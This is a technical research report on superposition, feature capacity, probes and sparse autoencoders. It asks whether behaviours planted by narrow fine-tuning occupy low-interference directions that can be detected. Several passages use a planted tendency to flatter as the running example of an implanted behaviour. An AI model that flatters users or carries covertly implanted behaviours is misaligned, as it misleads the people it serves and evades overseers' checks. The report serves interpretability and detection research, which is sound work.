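A feature must matter more to get its own dimension when the layer is more crowded. With a single dimension, the formula reduces to (k − 1)/2, which grows without limit as features become rarer, much like the threshold in the two-feature example. With many dimensions, the required importance levels off because the remaining features can spread out over the other dimensions.

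Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, reduced crowding directly by adding neurons. They trained networks to detect whether an input satisfied at least one of eight clauses, each requiring four particular bits to be on. A network with 8 hidden neurons classified 78.7 per cent of test inputs correctly. The researchers then split every neuron in two, divided its incoming weights between the halves and trained further, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy reached 99.4 per cent when each clause's weights stayed together and 88.7 per cent when the split was random. Across their Boolean tasks, capacity as Scherlis and colleagues define it rose along with accuracy. These results support the link between crowding and interference in small networks, but the experiment didn't test how much more a single feature must matter to win a whole dimension.

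Natural features are unlikely to be equally important. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a related model in which importance falls as a power of a feature's rank. If the r-th feature in Scherlis and colleagues' model has importance 1/r, and there are 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and very high kurtosis, about 200 features get a dimension each and the other 9,800 share the remaining 800. A planted feature would have to be about as important as the 200th natural feature to get its own dimension. That is about 24 times as important as the median feature, with roughly 600 times the loss at stake.

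A feature that doesn't matter enough to get a whole dimension can still be readable. In the example with equal features, each natural feature has a capacity of 0.1. Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, capacity is the squared correlation between a feature's value and the reading along its direction. The reading therefore explains only 10 per cent of the variance in the true value. But a feature with k = 100 and variance 1 is active on one input in a hundred, with a magnitude of 10 when active. On the same scale, the interference has a standard deviation of 3. Each occurrence therefore moves the reading by more than three standard deviations, so a detector would find many of them, along with some false alarms.

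### One dense feature among rare ones

The formula for how much more a feature must matter assumes that all features have the same kurtosis. A planted feature may be much denser than the natural features around it, so the formula doesn't directly apply to it. Scherlis and colleagues don't work out this case, but their derivation extends to it. If the features are independent and each has its own kurtosis kᵢ, the factor k − 1 in the loss becomes kᵢ − 1 for feature i, and the interference term doesn't change.

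The earlier example has 1,000 dimensions and 9,999 natural features of importance 1, each active on one input in a hundred (k = 100). If the planted feature takes one dimension, the natural features share the other 999, which makes λ about 8.5. The planted feature gets the dimension when V is above λ, the same threshold as before, as long as its kurtosis is at least 3.

But requiring every feature to have variance 1 hides the effect of density. An active feature has magnitude 1/√p, so each occurrence adds V/p to the target, which is less for a denser feature with the same V. A natural feature adds 100 per occurrence, while a planted feature with p = 0.1 and V = 8.5 adds only 85 yet gets a whole dimension.

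If the planted feature is dense enough that its kurtosis k₁ is below 3, it has increasing returns and gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Dropping it increases the loss by (k₁ − 1)V², while taking a dimension away from the natural features increases their loss by about 2λ². The planted feature gets the dimension when (k₁ − 1)V² exceeds 2λ². The table compares the required values with those of one natural feature.

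| Density of the planted feature | Its kurtosis | Required effect per occurrence | Required loss at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 8.5 times | 72 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.85 times | 6.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.24 times | 1.4 times |

Density therefore greatly reduces the loss that a planted feature must have at stake to win a whole dimension. A planted feature that is as rare as its competitors needs 72 times as much loss at stake as a natural feature, while one that is active half the time needs hardly more than a natural feature does. As in the two-feature example, a rare feature is seldom active at the same time as those that share its dimensions, so it gains little from the last bit of capacity. The advantage of density again disappears for a feature that is always active with the same magnitude (k = 1), because the bias can reproduce it.

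The row that applies to a fine-tuned behaviour depends on whether you measure its density over the fine-tuning data alone or also over ordinary text.

The calculation also assumes that the natural features give up capacity equally. Each of the 9,999 would lose about 0.0001 of a dimension, which is negligible, but thousands of directions would have to change slightly. A short fine-tuning run might instead clear a dimension by taking capacity from a few features, which would then be represented much less well. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) connects capacity with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new, and describes features as competing for finite representational resources.

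### Does the price carry over to the ReLU model?

Scherlis and colleagues also varied the importance of one feature in the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues. With 6 features in 3 dimensions, the quadratic formula implies that a feature never needs a V above 2.5, or about six times the loss at stake, to win a whole dimension. But in the ReLU model, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with 6 features in 5 dimensions. The ReLU model also had a large region in which a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, whereas in the quadratic model it rose steadily.

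The geometry of antipodal pairs likely explains this. In D dimensions, at most 2D nonzero directions can have no positive overlap with one another, and D antipodal pairs reach that limit. Six nonnegative features therefore fit into three dimensions with errors only when both members of a pair are active, which happens with probability p². If one feature takes a whole dimension, the other five must share two dimensions, where the limit is four. The network must then drop a feature or make errors on inputs with only one active feature. Either adds a loss proportional to p instead of p², so the importance needed for a dedicated dimension grows roughly as 1/p. With five dimensions, the other five features fit easily into the remaining four.

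The formula can also overestimate the threshold for a ReLU network. For three features in two dimensions, it approaches V = 2, which means four times the loss at stake. In the corresponding ReLU example above, a feature as dense as the other two only had to be more important than them. The ratio (N − 1)/(D − 1) is therefore a poor guide to the exact threshold in another model, though the idea of comparing the value of capacity across features still applies.

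The two models also differ in how the length of a feature's vector relates to its overlap with other features. In the quadratic model, all partly represented features form one large group, in which a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector. As a vector grows longer, it becomes closer to orthogonal to the others. At capacity 1 it separates from the group, and its length can then change without affecting its capacity. In Guo and colleagues' networks, however, more frequent features had less interference but slightly shorter vectors. A long vector for a planted feature is therefore not evidence of low overlap unless we know which kind of model the network resembles.

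### Related features can help each other

So far, interference has only done harm, because the features were independent. When features tend to occur together, overlap can improve the readings. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the ReLU model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The features were known in advance, as in a toy model, but their correlations were realistic.

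In this model, the reading of word i before the ReLU is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

Suppose the network stores "Christmas" with a squared length of 0.5, and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with that of "December". Before the bias is added, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.5 when it appears alone and 0.8 when "December" is also present, which is closer to the correct value of 1. A negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false reading of 0.3 when "December" appears without "Christmas".

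The word "Beatles" shows the effect in a trained network. The network hardly recovered the word when it was the only one in the input, but on ordinary passages it explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. In 81 per cent of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The researchers note that such words are too infrequent to occupy nearly independent dimensions.

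Correlated features can also be easy to read without dedicated dimensions. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, with neighbouring months close together and no two orthogonal, but a linear decoder still explained 98 per cent of the variance in the months. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in what the researchers call linear superposition, meaning that they overlapped with other words but a linear decoder could explain at least half of their variance. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level. A linear probe may therefore read a frequent planted feature much better than a rare natural one, even if both are in superposition.

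The number of available dimensions affects which arrangement the network learns. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the features' directions also formed a circle. With 6 to 10, they formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 they were orthogonal. In the text networks, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal at a width where those for the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

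Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favors helpful overlap. A network that stores every feature at full strength and filters out the interference needs squared lengths that add up to about N. If the features are so correlated that D combinations capture nearly all their variation, a network can store just those combinations, with squared lengths that add up to D. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the second total is less than a tenth of the first. Words with related meanings formed clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

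A separate dimension for a planted feature can be worth much less if the feature is correlated with a natural one. For example, two features a and b in a linear network might each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Storing only their normalised sum, (a + b)/√2, preserves 95 per cent of their combined variance. A second dimension for their difference would recover the remaining 0.1, while using that dimension for an unrelated feature with variance 1 would recover 1. Errors on both correlated features would have to weigh ten times as heavily in the loss for the two uses to be equally valuable.

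A planted tendency to flatter could merge with an existing feature for praise, and a probe for flattery might then also respond to sincere compliments. If the behaviour and its topic always occur together in the fine-tuning data, separating them does not lower the loss. Adding examples of the topic without the behaviour would make the loss depend on distinguishing the two.

Prieto and colleagues describe their text model as deliberately simple and do not fully explain when helpful overlap dominates. Their results still show that a feature with a high density and a high weight in the loss need not be orthogonal to the other features when some of them are closely related to it.

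### Features can share a neuron by accident

Even a layer with enough neurons to give every feature its own may mix some of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. They found that regularisation (penalties on weights or activations) and noise in the neurons could both cause it. Random starting weights can link two unrelated features to the same neuron, and training can strengthen the overlap instead of removing it.

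The chance of such collisions falls slowly as a network gets wider. Suppose each of 256 features initially favours one of m neurons at random. Each of the 32,640 pairs of features then has a 1/m chance of favouring the same neuron. With 256 neurons, the expected number of colliding pairs is about 128. With 4,096 neurons, sixteen times the number of features, it is still about 8.

Training removes some collisions because they increase the loss. But if two nonnegative features use the same neuron with opposite signs and never occur together, a ReLU readout makes no error on either of them. Training then doesn't push them apart, even though each could have had its own neuron, because separating them wouldn't lower the loss. In this kind of incidental mixing, the feature directions overlap, unlike those of the rotated but orthogonal pair described at the start.

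Narrow fine-tuning could likewise leave an accidental overlap in place if it involves a natural feature that never appears in the fine-tuning texts.

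## How can one tell whether a feature in a real network has a low-interference dimension?

In a toy model, researchers can calculate a feature's capacity from the weights, because each column of W is the direction of a known feature. In a language model, they can estimate the direction of a planted feature from labelled examples, but the capacity formula also requires the directions of all the other features, and nobody knows those directions or how many features there are.

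Capacity looks too high if the list of other features is incomplete. Suppose a feature of length one has squared overlaps with all the others that add up to 10, so its capacity is 1/11, or 0.09. A researcher who has found only 8 per cent of the others, with typical overlaps, gets a sum of 0.8 and a capacity of 0.56. Duplicates in the list make capacity look too low. If the list contains three near-copies of the planted feature, each with a dot product of 0.9 with it, even a feature with a dedicated dimension seems to have a capacity of only 0.29.

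Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that measures based on weights require the true features, which are known only in toy models. For real networks, researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as how accurately a probe reads the feature. However, a feature can be easy to read for reasons unrelated to overlap.

### Overlap, size and constant shift

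Shi and colleagues split a linear reading into the signal, the interference and a remainder. If the remainder consists of a constant vector c, present on every input, and noise, the reading of feature i along a direction v is

v · h = (v · Wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (v · Wⱼ)xⱼ + v · c + noise

A longer feature vector increases the first term, and less overlap with other features shrinks the second. A constant shift changes the third term by the same amount on every input.

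The following example and the later calculations based on it are this report's own. In the example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 natural features in random directions of length one, and 50 of them are active at a time, each with value 1. The squared dot products of a unit vector with 1,000 orthogonal axes add up to 1, so its squared dot product with a random direction averages 1/1,000. The interference from the 50 active features therefore has a variance of about 0.05 on any reading, or a standard deviation of about 0.22.

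A planted feature of length 1 in another random direction raises the reading by 1, or about 4.5 standard deviations. At length 3, the increase is about 13 standard deviations. The feature's squared overlaps with the natural features sum to 10,000/1,000 = 10 in both cases, but its capacity rises from 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11 to 9/(9 + 10) = 9/19. A feature of length 1 reaches the same capacity and the same signal strength in standard deviations if its summed squared overlap falls to a ninth.

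| Planted feature | Length | Summed squared overlap | Signal, in standard deviations | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 1/11 |
| Long | 3 | 10 | 13.4 | 9/19 |
| Low overlap | 1 | 10/9 | 13.4 | 9/19 |
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 0 | no interference | 1 |

The long feature and the low-overlap one can't be told apart by their capacity or by how easily they are detected. The conjecture about planted features concerns overlap, so anyone testing it has to report length and summed squared overlap separately, as Elhage and colleagues did for their networks with 20 features. The two features also affect their neighbours differently. When active, the long one typically changes the reading of a natural feature by about 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the low-overlap one.

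A constant shift doesn't indicate when the behaviour is active, but an average over many texts can't distinguish it from a feature that is only sometimes active. A feature of length 3 that is active on one input in ten raises the average reading by 0.3, the same amount as a constant shift of length 0.3. The variance of the readings does distinguish them, because the feature adds 9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the shift adds none.

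### What an accurate probe shows

In the example, a probe could measure the activation along the planted direction and classify the feature as present whenever the result is above half the feature's length. On a test set where half the inputs contain the feature, this probe is right about 98.7 per cent of the time for the feature of length 1 and almost always for the feature of length 3. High accuracy on such a balanced test is therefore only weak evidence of low interference.

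The difference becomes large when the feature is rare. If the planted feature is active on one input in 200, like the natural ones, about 72 per cent of the alarms for the feature of length 1 are false, while the longer feature still has practically no false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases.

The share of variance that a linear reading explains also depends on density. For the feature of length 1, a linear reading explains 9 per cent of the variance when the feature is active on one input in 200 and 83 per cent when it is active on half of the inputs, although its direction and length are the same in both cases. Comparing a planted feature tested at a density of one half with a natural feature tested at its natural density would therefore favour the planted one even if both had the same overlap.

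Overlap with related features matters more than these averages suggest. Suppose a natural feature for sincere praise has a dot product of 0.5 with a planted feature for flattery, both of length 1. On texts with praise but no flattery, the average reading is 0.5, which equals the threshold, so about half of these texts trigger a false alarm. A test set without sincere praise would not reveal the problem. Tripling the length of the flattery vector also hides it, because the threshold is then 1.5 and the praise still adds only 0.5.

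A probe can also avoid the overlap. If its training data include praise without flattery, it can learn a direction at right angles to the praise feature. It then keeps 87 per cent of the flattery signal and no longer responds to praise. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the overlap between two feature directions from the overlap between a feature direction and a probe's direction. A successful probe shows that the feature can be read along some direction with little interference on the test inputs, but the feature's own direction may still overlap with many others.

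Researchers can instead estimate the feature's own direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the feature from the average on texts with it. But the result also includes any other features that are more active in one set than in the other. If the feature is flattery, and praise is active in 80 per cent of the texts with flattery and 30 per cent of those without, the estimate includes half of the praise vector. To avoid this, the two sets of texts must match in everything but flattery.

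A probe may also detect something the network never learned to represent as a feature. Shi and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which probes on a randomly initialised network scored 0.89 for castling rights. Castling rights are correlated with the move number and the form of the game transcript, so even an untrained network carried enough information for the probes to use. For a planted behaviour, the corresponding check is to train the same probe on the model before fine-tuning. If it works about as well there, it is probably detecting the topic of the texts rather than the behaviour.

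A researcher can estimate interference more directly, without a list of the other features, by measuring how much the readings along the planted feature's direction vary on inputs where that feature is absent. In the example, this variance is 0.05 for a feature of any length in a random direction, and it would be zero for a feature with a dedicated dimension. Real activations also contain noise, so it makes sense to compare the variance with that along other directions in the same layer. Only features that are active in the chosen texts contribute to the variance, and frequent features contribute more than rare ones.

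### The answer depends on the decoder

A decoder is any rule that recovers feature values from activations. Shi and colleagues return to the example of two independent on-or-off features, each active with probability p, stored in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂. They ask what share of the variance in x₁ different decoders can explain.

A ReLU decoder fails only when both features are on, as before, so its expected squared error for x₁ is p². The variance of x₁ is p(1 − p), and the share explained is

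1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01, and it approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

The best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance at every density. Both features contribute equally to the variance of h, and a weighted copy of h plus a constant can't separate their contributions. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because x₂ lowers the reading for x₁ whenever it is active, even if x₁ is inactive. A researcher who used only linear regression would conclude that the network represents each feature poorly, even though a ReLU in the next layer could recover both almost perfectly. The linear decoder is better than the ReLU only for features with a density above 1/3.

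Most probes, however, are classifiers, which apply a threshold to a linear reading. With a threshold of h = 0.5, the classifier makes the same errors as the ReLU decoder, and at p = 0.01 it is right on 99.99 per cent of inputs. The same two features therefore appear half-readable under linear regression and almost perfectly separate under a linear classifier, although they lie in exactly opposite directions. The classifier fails only on inputs where the second feature is active, where it misses every occurrence of the first.

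With many features, the width a layer needs depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads every feature to a fixed accuracy, whichever k of them are active, needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of k. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features matching the activation can work with a width proportional to k, if the feature directions are suitable. Both growth rates leave out logarithmic factors.

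A more powerful decoder isn't always better for studying a network. Each layer of a language model applies linear maps and simple nonlinear functions, so a slow search procedure might recover values that the network itself can't use. Some designers of sparse autoencoders restrict their encoders for this reason, but Shi and colleagues note that the argument lacks an empirical test.

### Comparing a direction with a dictionary

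A sparse autoencoder provides candidate directions for the natural features. Researchers can then scale a planted direction and each candidate to length one and take their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If the candidates were the network's true features, the squared cosines would give the missing overlaps in the capacity formula.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders find the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features with random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and the correct number of active entries. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

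In one version of the data, the features' densities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries on each input, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When all 3,200 features were equally dense, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and another type recovered three.

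The frequent features had no geometric advantage in this experiment. The researchers drew every direction in the same way, so each feature's squared overlaps with the others added up to about 32, whether it was frequent or rare. They also drew the strengths of all active features from the same distribution. A frequent planted feature could therefore have a clear match in a dictionary that lacks most rare natural features, even if it is as much in superposition as they are.

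Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 dictionary entries. In one control, they held each entry close to its random starting direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8, and trained everything else normally. The controls scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests:

| Test | Trained autoencoder | Control |
|---|---|---|
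| How well short descriptions predict when entries are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own feature directions. One control required each dictionary entry to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. This still allows a rotation of 37 degrees, so an entry that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. A more informative control kept the dictionary fixed at its random start. It explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a trained autoencoder of the same type. With another type of autoencoder, the fixed dictionary matched the trained version at recognising concepts in one setting, with a score of 0.70.

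Shi and colleagues add that the encoder and thresholds were still trained in these fixed dictionaries, so the controls were not random throughout. They also point to an experiment on GPT-2 small that tested whether editing a few entries could reproduce the effect of changing a name in the prompt. A fixed random dictionary did much worse than trained ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence against particular tests than against dictionaries in general.

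Random dictionary entries would be a serious problem for the capacity formula. The sum of squared cosines, averaged over all directions in a space, always equals the number of dictionary entries divided by the number of dimensions, which was 32 in the Gemma experiment. With random entries, a planted feature of length one would appear to have a capacity of about 1/33 even if it had a dedicated dimension in the network, and a larger dictionary would make the figure smaller. A planted feature's sum is informative only when compared with the sums for other directions, and only if the dictionary has captured real features.

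Even a complete and correct dictionary would show overlap between features, and overlap does not always cause interference. Suppose a network stores the features "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend" in two dimensions, and "weekend" is active whenever one of the two days is. The network can give each feature's direction a squared length of 2/3, with a dot product of −1/3 between the two days and 1/3 between each day and "weekend". On a Saturday, the reading for "Saturday" is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, the reading for "Sunday" is −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, and the reading for "weekend" is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. All three readings are exactly right, although each feature has a capacity of only 2/3.

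Prieto and colleagues show that a linear autoencoder can avoid this kind of error completely if the number of independent ways the features vary is no larger than the number of dimensions. So a large cosine between the planted feature's direction and a dictionary entry is a reason to test inputs on which the entry's feature is active and the planted one is not.

### Removing a direction

Researchers can also subtract the activations' component along a direction and observe what else changes. This deletes the planted feature, whatever its length, along with the part of every other feature that lies along that direction. In the example with 10,000 features, each natural feature loses on average a thousandth of its squared length, and these losses add up to 10, the summed squared overlap. The side effects on natural features therefore depend on their overlap with the direction, not on the length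 of the planted vector.

These side effects can be too small to notice. The 50 active natural features together have a squared length of about 50, and removing the planted feature's direction reduces it by only about 0.05. A model could therefore keep its other abilities even if the planted feature overlaps with natural ones as much as a random direction does. A fair test compares the damage with the damage from removing random directions, and includes texts on which related features are active.

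The effect on behaviour also depends on how the rest of the network uses the direction. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers switched off a single neuron that responded to French text in each of two models. The loss rose by 8 per cent in the model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 per cent in the one with 6.9 billion, which hardly depended on the neuron.

Large activations do not guarantee a large effect either. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, an autoencoder used 593 dictionary entries for a cluster around one direction along which activations varied strongly. When researchers replaced the component along that direction with its value from other inputs, the model's output barely changed after the first token. Conversely, one component of some concept vectors contained only 6 to 7 per cent of their variance, but swapping it between two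 concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent.

If a component includes a constant shift, the replacement value determines whether the shift is removed. Setting the component to zero removes the shift from every input and may change behaviour on all kinds of text, which could look like interference with natural features. Setting it to its average keeps the shift and removes only the variation between inputs. If the side effects appear only with zero, the constant shift is the likely cause. Studies differ in which value they use, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across them.

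### Measuring a whole layer

Bereska and colleagues estimate the amount of superposition in a layer without a list of its true features. They train a sparse autoencoder and add up how strongly each dictionary entry is active over many inputs. If pᵢ is entry i's share of the total, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one of the four has 97 per cent of the total and the others have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

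The researchers checked the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons. The values they obtained through an autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with those calculated from the models' weights. They also tested small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, tasks in which the features are not sparse. When they reduced the number of dimensions in these models, the measure rose but stopped at about 1, and performance then declined. This fits the toy-model prediction that dense features don't share dimensions. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active at least sometimes, which corresponded to 5,600 effective features.

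Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than as a literal count, because it depends on the quality and size of the autoencoder. When the penalty on activity was too weak, the number of effective features kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary.

The measure also describes a layer as a whole, so it can't show whether one particular feature has a dimension of its own. It can change even when no overlap has changed. In the example with 10,000 equally active natural features, a perfect autoencoder would give a superposition of 10. An added planted feature of length 3 that is active on half of all inputs would account for about 3 per cent of the total activity and lower the measure to about 8.7, although all the natural features would keep their directions.

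## Are natural features in language models really rare and superposed?

Some natural features are not rare, although the conjecture contrasts planted features with natural ones that are rare and share dimensions. A language model learns from ordinary text how far along a passage it is, for example, and that information is useful at every word. If frequency and importance decide how a network stores a feature, such natural features should be as well separated from the rest as any planted one. Researchers have studied how frequency affects single words, facts and the entries of sparse autoencoders, but few have measured how much the features overlap.

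### Frequent and rare tokens

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are convenient natural features because researchers can list them all and count how often each appears. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that token frequencies roughly follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If the exponent is exactly 1, the tenth most common token is ten times rarer than the most common one, and the thousandth is a thousand times rarer. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 1,000 most common would then make up about two thirds of all text.

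Liu and colleagues trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features to see how a network stores features with such unequal frequencies. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With strong weight decay, the networks stored about as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. Most of the stored features were the most frequent ones, and they interfered little with each other. When weight decay was replaced with a penalty that pushed every feature's vector towards length one, the networks stored all the features.

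In these fuller networks, frequent features had an advantage over rare ones but did not get dedicated dimensions. Their vectors were slightly longer than 1, while those of rare features were slightly shorter. In m dimensions, the group of longer vectors could include up to about m²/2 features, whose squared overlaps with one another averaged about 1/m. Random directions have the same average overlap, but the trained ones mostly spread it more evenly. In a group of about 5,000 features, the most that 100 dimensions allow, each feature's squared overlaps with the others would add up to 49, giving it a capacity of only 1/50. The rare features overlapped even more, in some networks almost completely, and adding dimensions barely helped them.

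Frequent features had longer vectors in this experiment but slightly shorter ones in that of Guo and colleagues. The two experiments used different ranges of frequencies and different penalties on vector length, and either difference could explain the disagreement. It therefore remains unclear from toy models whether planting a feature that occurs frequently makes its vector longer.

Real language models seem to resemble the fuller networks. Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices of models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. An output matrix has one vector for each token, which turns the final activations into that token's score. There are many more tokens than dimensions, and none of the vectors had length zero, so many of them must overlap. Their squared overlaps averaged roughly 1/m, though the measurements were noisy.

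The loss gives less direct evidence. If a model stored only the most frequent tokens, the toy model predicts that its loss would fall with width m as 1/m raised to the power α − 1, where α is the exponent of the token frequencies. When α is close to 1, widening such a model would barely reduce its loss. If a model stored all tokens with some overlap, the part of its loss that depends on width would be proportional to 1/m. The researchers fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to the real models, close to the exponent of 1 predicted for overlapping storage. But wider models usually have more layers too, and the researchers acknowledge that loss due to limited depth could follow a similar curve.

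These measurements show that tokens share dimensions, but not that rare tokens share more than frequent ones, because Liu and colleagues didn't break down the overlaps in the real models by frequency. Tokens may not show the severe crowding of rare features seen in the toy model, which appeared when there were more than about m²/2 features in m dimensions. Even for a small model like GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, that threshold is nearly 300,000, well above the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A model could represent far more concepts in its middle layers than it has tokens, but nobody can count them.

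### Facts a model has seen often

Frequency also affects how simply a model represents a fact. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen relations, such as a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to build a linear map from the model's representation of the subject, in a middle layer, to its representation of the answer in the last layer. They then used the map to edit the subject's representation. If the relation was linear, editing the representation of "Miles Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the" could change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

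The researchers counted how often the subject and answer of each fact appeared together in the training text, and averaged these counts over each relation. The averages had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality scores. Relations with more than about 1,000 joint appearances had an average score above 0.9 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when given five examples, but the edits worked in only 44 per cent of cases. The model could recall many of these rare facts without representing them in a way that one linear map could capture.

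This result may have little to do with competition for dimensions. Merullo and colleagues tested the OLMo models at several points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and found that the threshold did not depend on the stage of training. A thousand appearances in 41 billion tokens are about fifty times as dense as a thousand in 2 trillion. In the toy models, the outcome depends on density, so if the same were true here, the threshold should have changed during training. It looks more like the number of examples a model needs to learn the relation.

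On that reading, fine-tuning data could easily provide enough examples, since Sheshadri and colleagues use thousands of conversations or tens of thousands of documents for each behaviour. The behaviour could become linear quickly even if it is rare in ordinary text. But the evidence is a correlation across relations that differ in many other ways, and learning a behaviour in fine-tuning may not work like learning a fact. Merullo and colleagues also leave open whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods. And because the causality score doesn't measure overlap, a relation could have a perfect linear map and still share its directions with many other features.

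### Concepts missing from a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct test, because researchers can check whether an autoencoder's dictionary has an entry for a concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of them. Larger dictionaries contained rarer concepts, and according to a blogger's *Literature Review* of the paper, a concept's frequency in the training data strongly predicted whether it had an entry.

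The model could name the missing boroughs, so the information was somewhere in the network. Their absence from the autoencoder doesn't show that the model stores them in a more tangled way, because the autoencoder itself is biased towards frequent features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives one reason for this bias. Training adjusts a dictionary entry only when its feature is active, so the average adjustment is proportional to the feature's density. The entry for a feature active on one token in 10,000 is adjusted, on average, a hundredth as much as the entry for one active on one token in 100. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this factor and learns rare features better.

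An autoencoder can also fail to learn a concept because it is too rare in the autoencoder's own training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, in a set of labelled bird photographs, too few birds had purple underparts for the autoencoder to learn an entry for them. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed the colour. Korznikov and colleagues had found the same bias against rare features in artificial data where frequent and rare features overlapped equally. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that a rare natural feature suffers more interference than a frequent one.

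### Which entries recur

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts share only some of their entries. An entry that reappears across autoencoders is more likely to reflect something in the network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and took the entries of one as a reference. They counted a reference entry as present in another autoencoder if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any entry there. About 52 per cent of the reference entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

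The stable entries were easier to understand. The researchers had a language model describe each entry in words and then predict from the description which pieces of text would activate it. Stable entries were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have all these predictions correct. Descriptions of unstable entries often mentioned fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while those of stable entries more often mentioned whole phrases or a word's role in a sentence.

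Stable entries were also active more often, on 0.44 per cent of tokens compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable ones. To control for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing the stable entries still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to the model's predictions, so frequency alone doesn't explain their greater importance. Strength may explain part of it, because stable entries were more likely to have high values when active and the test didn't control for that. The comparison of descriptions didn't control for frequency, which could account for some of the 4.5-fold difference.

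These low frequencies are weak evidence of how rare natural features are. The autoencoders kept exactly 64 of their 16,384 entries active on each token, so the average entry had to be active on 0.39 per cent of tokens regardless of the network's own features.

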